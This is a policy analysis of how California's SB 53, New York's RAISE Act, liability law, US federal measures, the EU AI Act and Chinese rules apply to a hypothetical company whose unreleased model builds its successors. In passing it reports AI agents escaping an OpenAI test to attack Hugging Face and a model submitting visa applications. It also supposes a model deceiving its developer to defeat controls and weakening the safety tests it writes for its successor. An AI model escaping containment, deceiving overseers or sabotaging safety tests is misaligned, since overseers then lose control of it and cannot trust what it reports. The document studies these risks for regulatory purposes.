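No law in force in the United States fines developers for racing, though such a fine would give both developers in the game above a reason to pace. A developer may keep a model inside the company, have it build its successor, and repeat the process indefinitely. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report privately to the state on their internal use of models. New York will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027. Otherwise, only general law applies, under which courts award damages after harm and sometimes order dangerous conduct to stop.

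A hypothetical San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue shows how these rules apply. It trains a model, M1, with 2 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. M1 builds M2, M2 builds M3, and the company has set no date or condition for ending the series.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. The San Francisco company becomes a large frontier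 developer on the day it starts training M1, because the definition counts the computing power a developer intends to use.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it addresses that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. Two of the ten required topics bear directly on the loop. The company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But the act sets no minimum standard for these practices. A framework that let M1 start on M2 after one afternoon of testing might well satisfy the act, provided the company described the testing accurately.

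The duty to comply makes a company's promises partly enforceable. Suppose the company promises in its framework to have every new model tested by outsiders before using it to develop the next one. If it skips the test on M3, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.05% of this company's annual revenue, probably far less than it would gain by having M3's successor, M4, sooner. The company can also withdraw the promise. It then has 30 days to publish the changed framework and justify the change, and it could use M3 to build M4 during that time.

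The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, and the act gives the office no power to stop the work. The company does not have to publish the act's other main disclosure, a transparency report on each new model, because that is due only when a developer makes the model available to third parties, which this company never does.

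"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework therefore covers a self-improvement loop that could foreseeably lead to a model escaping control and causing harm on that scale, but not one that gradually gives a single company extraordinary power without such an incident.

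Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The threshold for an incident is also high. The July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's test did too little harm to qualify, except perhaps as a case of a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls. Such deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-out qualifies.

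The act's whistleblower protections may be its most useful part for detecting a secret self-improvement loop. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report directly to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to prevent them from reporting. A researcher who runs the loop but has no safety duties has only the older, general protection for employees who report violations of the law.

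California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, lists the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out, including safety procedures before training, yearly third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 1047 would have required the San Francisco company to have safety procedures in place before it trained M2. SB 53 requires the company to write documents and follow them, but it doesn't forbid the loop or set a minimum time between one model and the next.

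### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the codified text at Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which gives the same effective date for the amended act.

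The amendments removed the act's only outright prohibition. The original bill barred large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The replacement text, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), copies SB 53's definitions and thresholds almost word for word and requires a framework on the same ten topics.

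New York's law is stricter than California's SB 53 in a few places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also has broad power to make rules, which it could use to require more detail than California does.

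New York also comes close to requiring approval before development. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a covered model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The rule covers development, so a company running a recursive self-improvement loop in New York would have to file even if it never released anything. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. However, the company only has to file and pay, and the office does not have to find that the model is safe. A San Francisco company could also avoid the rule by doing none of the work in New York.

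| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | The same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state office accepts |
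| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Filing before development | None | Disclosure statement and payment |
| Effect on the loop | Disclosure only | Disclosure only, after a filing |

Accounts of New York's new penalties differ. BillTrack50 gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation. Under either account, the penalties are small for a company that meets the revenue test.

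Two other New York State Senate bills address gaps in the act. One would have the office adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The other concerns outside verifiers who would check that a developer follows its own framework. Minimum standards could in principle include a delay between a model's completion and its use in research, but the first bill would have to pass and the regulations adopted under it would have to include such a delay.

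### Models under the 10^26 threshold

It would take 100,000 H100 chips about 29 days to perform 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, if each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. When legislators chose this threshold, it roughly picked out the most capable models, but it may no longer do so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

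SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10^25. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the act does not cover the model. A second round of reinforcement learning of the same size would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the act would then cover it. The models Kaplan describes fall below the threshold if his figures include all post-training. If he counted only the initial runs, some of those models may be above it.

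Anthropic is almost certainly a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough to qualify, and by saying "most", Kaplan implies that some Claude models were above it. But the main duties (the framework, the summaries of internal use and the incident reports) apply only to models above the threshold. For smaller models, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents. Whistleblower protection is the exception and extends to dangers from foundation models of any size. A company that has never trained a model above the 10^26 threshold owes none of these duties, however capable its models are.

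This gap matters more for recursive self-improvement than for ordinary development. When a company trains a successor from scratch, the count restarts at zero. If the San Francisco company kept each generation to 9 × 10^25 operations, ten generations would use a total of 9 × 10^26, and SB 53 would cover none of them. The act's list of what counts toward the total does not mention the computing power that M1 uses to run experiments, write code or generate training data for M2. A prosecutor could argue that the list is not exhaustive, since the act provides only that the total "shall include" those items, but the argument is untested. The loop also tends to widen the gap. If M1 finds a way to train equally capable models with half the computation, a successor that would have needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations needs only 8 × 10^25 and is no longer covered.

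Outsiders cannot easily tell which models SB 53 covers. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so anyone relying on them would have overestimated how many models the law covers. Anthropic knows the true figures and has an interest in how legislators redraw the threshold, though Kaplan volunteered a fact that makes his own company look less regulated.

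By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions to match the actual frontier. It must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour a definition based on compute, because a developer can plan how much to use and an auditor can count it. Capability is closer to what makes a model dangerous, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. The legislature would have to pass any change. New York's counting rule is identical, so the RAISE Act will start with the same gap.

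### Negligence and product liability

General liability law applies to AI companies without any new statute and has no compute threshold. In a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Product liability holds sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Both normally require that someone has been harmed.

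Cases against OpenAI illustrate when liability law takes effect. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in San Francisco Superior Court, combines suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco over a chatbot that was already in public use. Florida sued in June 2026 on ten counts, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. A company that runs the loop in private does not sell M1, so product liability hardly applies to it. If M1 escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for negligence, but until something like that happens, no one has an injury to sue over.

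The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a company careful in advance, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. For example, if a developer worth $200 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. It therefore has a fifth of the incentive it should have to be careful, and the shortfall grows with the size of the disaster. As a result, liability works best for moderate, provable harms and worst for the disasters that people fear from an intelligence explosion.

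### California v. OpenAI

A court can also order conduct to stop, and California is asking for such an order. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about it. He also alleges that its conduct is a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights.

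Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, also seeks civil penalties, and counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 known incidents of "loss of control".

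The suit is relevant to recursive self-improvement because it targets testing inside the company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. If a judge accepts that careless internal testing can be a public nuisance, careless internal use of a model to build its successor could be one too. Complying with SB 53 would not in itself be a defence, because the act leaves duties under other laws intact.

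The loop in the San Francisco example would be a much harder case. Bonta can point to an attack that happened four months before he sued. To stop a loop that had not yet hurt anyone, he would have to convince a judge that M1's work on M2 seriously threatened the public, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. His experience with OpenAI suggests that this evidence would be hard to get. He complains that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A judge would also normally fit an order to the danger proved, so an order to improve containment and monitoring is more likely than a ban on using models for research.

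OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Even if OpenAI has been singled out, it may still have been careless. But lawsuits are limited in that an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals. A judgment could still influence them, because each would know that California might sue it next.

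### Federal attempts to override state laws

These modest state rules might not last, because a valid federal law overrides (pre-empts) any state law that conflicts with it. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has passed no such law so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then. EPIC's claim about presidents is well founded, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute.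 Its claim about agencies goes a little too far, since an agency can override state law if Congress has given it the power. The explainer site Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. A ruling there might not determine whether SB 53 survives, since SB 53 imposes different duties.

Congress could still pre-empt state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The pre-emption would apply to laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are laws of that kind. If Congress enacted the draft in early 2027, it would block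 such state laws until 2030, well past the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers. Suits like Bonta's could continue only if the final text spared general tort and consumer law.

Congress could set a single national duty to report incidents without displacing the rest of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because both acts let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Until Congress passes one, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January, unless a court intervenes.

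## The European Union's AI Act, with Chinese law for comparison

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators far more power over a developer that sells its models in Europe, though it does not forbid the loop either. The developer must assess and reduce the risks of its most capable models from the start of training. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the developer, demand safeguards or take a model off the market. Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to M1, the model that the San Francisco company never releases.

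### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its strictest rules for such models apply only to those with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. M1 was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the EU threshold. If the company limited a successor to 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under California's threshold, the model would still be at nine times the EU's.

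The European count is also harder to keep low. One of the act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles) includes in the count any computation spent generating synthetic training data. If the company trains M2 with 7 × 10^24 operations and M1 uses another 5 × 10^24 to write training data for it, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it may adjust the threshold. If M1 found a way to build an equally capable successor with a hundredth of the computation, the Commission could still bring that successor under the rules. California's legislature would have to amend the state's law to do the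 same.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", so it could cover the gradual concentration of power that SB 53's definition misses. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

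A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main pretraining run begins. The Commission could therefore know about M2 before M2 exists. But the developer does not have to wait for approval after giving notice, and may start training the same day.

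### What the Code of Practice adds

The act states these duties in general terms, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, but a developer that does not sign it must show compliance with the act in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

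Signatories have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter lists self-improvement as one possible cause.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies the passages on automated research. The code treats the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it. In a report on each model, they must describe how they use it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. A frank report on M1 would therefore describe much of the loop.

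Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Suppose the company signs the code, sells M1 in Europe, and then discovers that M1 has been weakening the safety tests it writes for M2. If this raises the risk above the level the company has declared acceptable, the company has to stop using M1 on M2 until it has fixed the problem. Nothing in SB 53 comes as close to requiring a company to pause recursive self-improvement.

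However, the company itself draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that includes a method for drawing this line and covers models a company only uses itself as well as those it sells. A developer could choose a looser method, though the Commission could challenge it. The code also has no penalties of its own, but the Commission fines breaches of the act, and a signatory that had ignored its own limit would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk. Finally, the report on a model is due before the developer puts the model on the European market, so a company that never puts it on that market might never have to write one.

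### Does the act reach a model that never leaves the company?

Under the act's text, the company has a good argument that M1 is exempt. The rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, which means making them available there for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on any model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.

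*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, treats the act as applying to a model's provider only once the model is placed on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says this leaves a structural gap for unreleased models because legislators had finished products in mind. It points out that OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face. On this reading, the duty to report serious incidents did not apply to that attack, which made loss of control a public issue.

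Pistillo avoids the market condition by distinguishing models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system adds the components that let it act, such as tools and access to computers. The act covers systems that a company has put into service, which it defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". The argument has four steps when applied to M1.

1. The company gives M1 the tools to write code and launch experiments, which turns it into part of an AI system.
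2. Researchers in the company's Paris office start to work with the system, so the company has put it into service for its own use in the EU.
3. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has thereby placed the model on the market.
4. M1 took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the duties for models with systemic risk apply.

The third step is essential because the act does not classify an agent's use for AI research as high-risk, so the rules for systems would by themselves require very little of the company.

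This step is also the most open to attack. Elsewhere, Pistillo rejects a broader exemption for researchers on the principle that a recital cannot override an article, and the company's lawyers could use the same principle against Recital 97. Pistillo could answer that a recital may still clarify an article, and that "placing on the market" needs clarifying. But under the same recital, the duties for models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption is probably the company's best defence, but Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote.

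The second step fails if everyone who uses M1 works in San Francisco. Pistillo's fallback is that the act also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. If M1 designs an experiment in California and the Paris office runs it, the act might still apply.

The Commission's guidelines support part of Pistillo's case. They treat in-house use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affects people's rights in the EU. The law firm Freshfields includes internal processes in its list of examples. The argument depends on whether building M2 is essential to a product. If the company eventually sells M4 in Europe and could not have built it without M1, M2 and M3, the Commission has a reasonable case that building M2 was essential. The company would reply that the phrase covers models that help to run a service,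 such as one that screens a bank's customers, and not models that help to develop later models. If the company never sells any model in the chain, the Commission has a much weaker case.

The act also excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might argue that M1 does nothing else. The act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from research aimed at products. To clarify the boundary, Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. That regulation defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would count as scientific research, but improving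 the training process for the next commercial model would not.

The analogy is helpful but not conclusive. EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and some projects that are clearly science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large. M1 would probably still fail the sole-purpose test. A general-purpose model rarely has only one purpose, and a company that also uses it to write contracts or answer staff questions is using it for something other than research. A developer could improve its chances by training a specialised model that only does AI research, although it would be odd for a safety law to reward that.

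Pistillo takes Article 2(8) to exclude research *on* a model before its first use, but not research that the model carries out. On this reading, M1 would lose the exclusion on the day the company put it to work. But M1's work is also development activity on M2, which nobody has yet used or sold, so under the article's wording the company could still claim the exclusion.

| What the San Francisco company does | Does the act cover M1? |
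|---|---|
| Sells M1 in Europe and also uses it to build M2 | Yes, including its internal use |
| Keeps M1 in-house, uses it in Paris and later sells M4 in Europe | Disputed, with a reasonable case for coverage |
| Keeps every model in-house but uses M1 in Paris | Disputed, with a weaker case |
| Keeps every model and all its output outside the EU | Almost certainly not |

Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose. If in-house use of general-purpose models were exempt, the act would still apply to weaker, specialised systems that companies use internally, but not to the most capable and dangerous ones. That would be strange, though legislators do sometimes write laws with strange effects. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether the act covers in-house use. Until it does, the Commission will enforce the act according to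 its own interpretation.

The first row of the table is much more certain. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main pretraining run and that the duty to manage systemic risk lasts throughout that life. If the company sells M1 in Europe and later trains it further with reinforcement learning, the result is legally the same model, whatever the company calls it. But if M2 has its own pretraining run, it is a new model, and the company can make the same argument again.

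### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models and require a developer to mitigate risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the San Francisco company, 3% is $60 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, although a developer with no plans to sell the model in Europe would surely contest this.

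The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and links the questions to the summer's incidents.

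On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control. He warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is publicly known to have used only one of these powers against a frontier developer, the power to request information.

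The AI Office has limited capacity. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at model developers. It may learn more about a self-improvement loop that runs entirely inside a company from this channel than from a formal request.

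A recall would do little to stop the loop in any case. If the Commission took M1 off the European market, the company could still use it in California to build M2, and would have some spare computing power to do so. The Commission's power to demand mitigation is more relevant. If an evaluation raised serious concern about M1, the Commission could argue that delaying M1's work on M2 is a suitable safeguard. No court has considered such a demand, and a company that disliked it could leave the European market, though losing European sales would probably cost a large developer more than the fine.

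### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but neither change affects recursive self-improvement.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This includes a research agent that a company builds on its own model. If the act applies to M1, the AI Office will therefore be able to examine both the model and the agent, instead of sharing the work with national authorities.

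The Omnibus did not resolve the main uncertainty about internal use, which is whether the act applies to it. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the research exclusions and the definition of placing on the market unchanged. Legislators amended the act during the summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped, but they had already reached political agreement on the changes.

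### Chinese law

China's binding rules also focus on what companies offer to the public. The main ones for developers of large models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures expressly exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a Chinese counterpart of M1. Other regulations cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. None of these rules sets a compute threshold or mentions systems that build their successors.

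China's research ethics rules apply earlier in development. Since December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research have needed an ethics committee. Outside experts must also review work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. Regulators could try to treat a self-improving research agent as one of these systems, but the rules were not written for such agents.

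Official guidance is more direct about the danger. In September 2025 China's internet regulator announced version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which treats the loss of human control over AI as a risk to guard against. The framework recommends that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model during research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A company running the loop could then go back to M2 if it noticed M3 misbehaving. The framework is not binding, and it does not limit how soon M3 may start work on M4.

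The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, highlights the framework's call for a system of AI safety assessments. It describes the science of such assessments as immature, in China and elsewhere, and considers good evaluations critical to China's attempt to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation. In an earlier study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely while still treating AI as an engine of economic growth. Both publications predate the acceleration that METR measured, but they give little reason to expect China to be the first to set a legal limit on recursive self-improvement.

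## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and federal review of new models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. In 2026 President Trump's administration instead asked developers for voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising to install safety controls and have outsiders audit them. Since June the government has also offered to test powerful models before their release. This testing is voluntary too, and a company that signs the accord and accepts testing may still let its newest model build the next one without delay.

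### What the companies signed

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the government on the day of the signing to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies train today.

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign. The accord asks for four layers of controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

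| Layer | What the company undertakes | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
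| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design resembles the way large companies control their accounts. But financial auditors check accounts against public rules and answer to a public regulator. The AI companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before their deadline for setting minimum standards, and each company will write its own standards. The board committees may also be less independent than they sound. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

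Mascellino lists no provision in the accord on recursive self-improvement, no limit on internal use and no power for an outsider to stop a training run. But the first layer applies during training, so a signatory that trained M1 would have to monitor the model even if the company never released it. If the monitors found that M1 was weakening the safety tests it wrote for M2, the board committee would have to ensure that the company fixed the problem. The committee might take M1 off the project, but company boards could already do that, and the accord does not specify when they must.

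### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, and companies face no penalty for missing the December dates, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return or was harmed by relying on it. If a signatory hires no auditor by 31 December and admits it, neither the government nor a rival has an obvious claim against the company.

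Lying about compliance would be riskier. If a signatory told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when it had not hired one, the Federal Trade Commission could act against it for deceiving consumers. The commission has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Investors could sue a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia if the lie had inflated its share price. California could also act if the company had copied the promise into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, since it must then keep the promise or withdraw it. A company can avoid most of this risk by promising and publishing little.

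That leaves political pressure. The administration awards federal contracts and decides on export licences, so a developer has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. But a president can overlook a broken promise by a company he likes and punish one he dislikes for an unrelated reason. In the game between Alpha and Beta, such an unpredictable penalty would not reliably make pacing the better choice.

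In the second version of that game, where each developer fears an unchecked race, neither needs the threat of a penalty as long as it can see that the other is pacing. Audits could help them see this, but under the accord the auditors report to each company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the results or show them to competitors. The auditors will also check whether the controls work, which reveals little about how fast a company is moving from one model to the next.

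### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, is responsible for following up on the accord. Trump did not specify its powers when he announced it on 4 October (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). A president may set up such a body to coordinate federal agencies, but it has no authority over private companies beyond what Congress has already given those agencies.

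Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which could include self-improvement. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

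A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the force's first "action". The same week, the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice-chairs, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

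No federal statute imposes a general duty to report a misbehaving model, so the warning depends on the companies' cooperation. The system could still alert the government if M1 escaped. It would probably not show that a company had cut the time between generations from six months to two, because no reportable incident would have occurred.

### Testing models before release

Federal testing of new models began with worries about hacking. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the administration's change of course to a new class of models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, that find security flaws extraordinarily fast. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks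 raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

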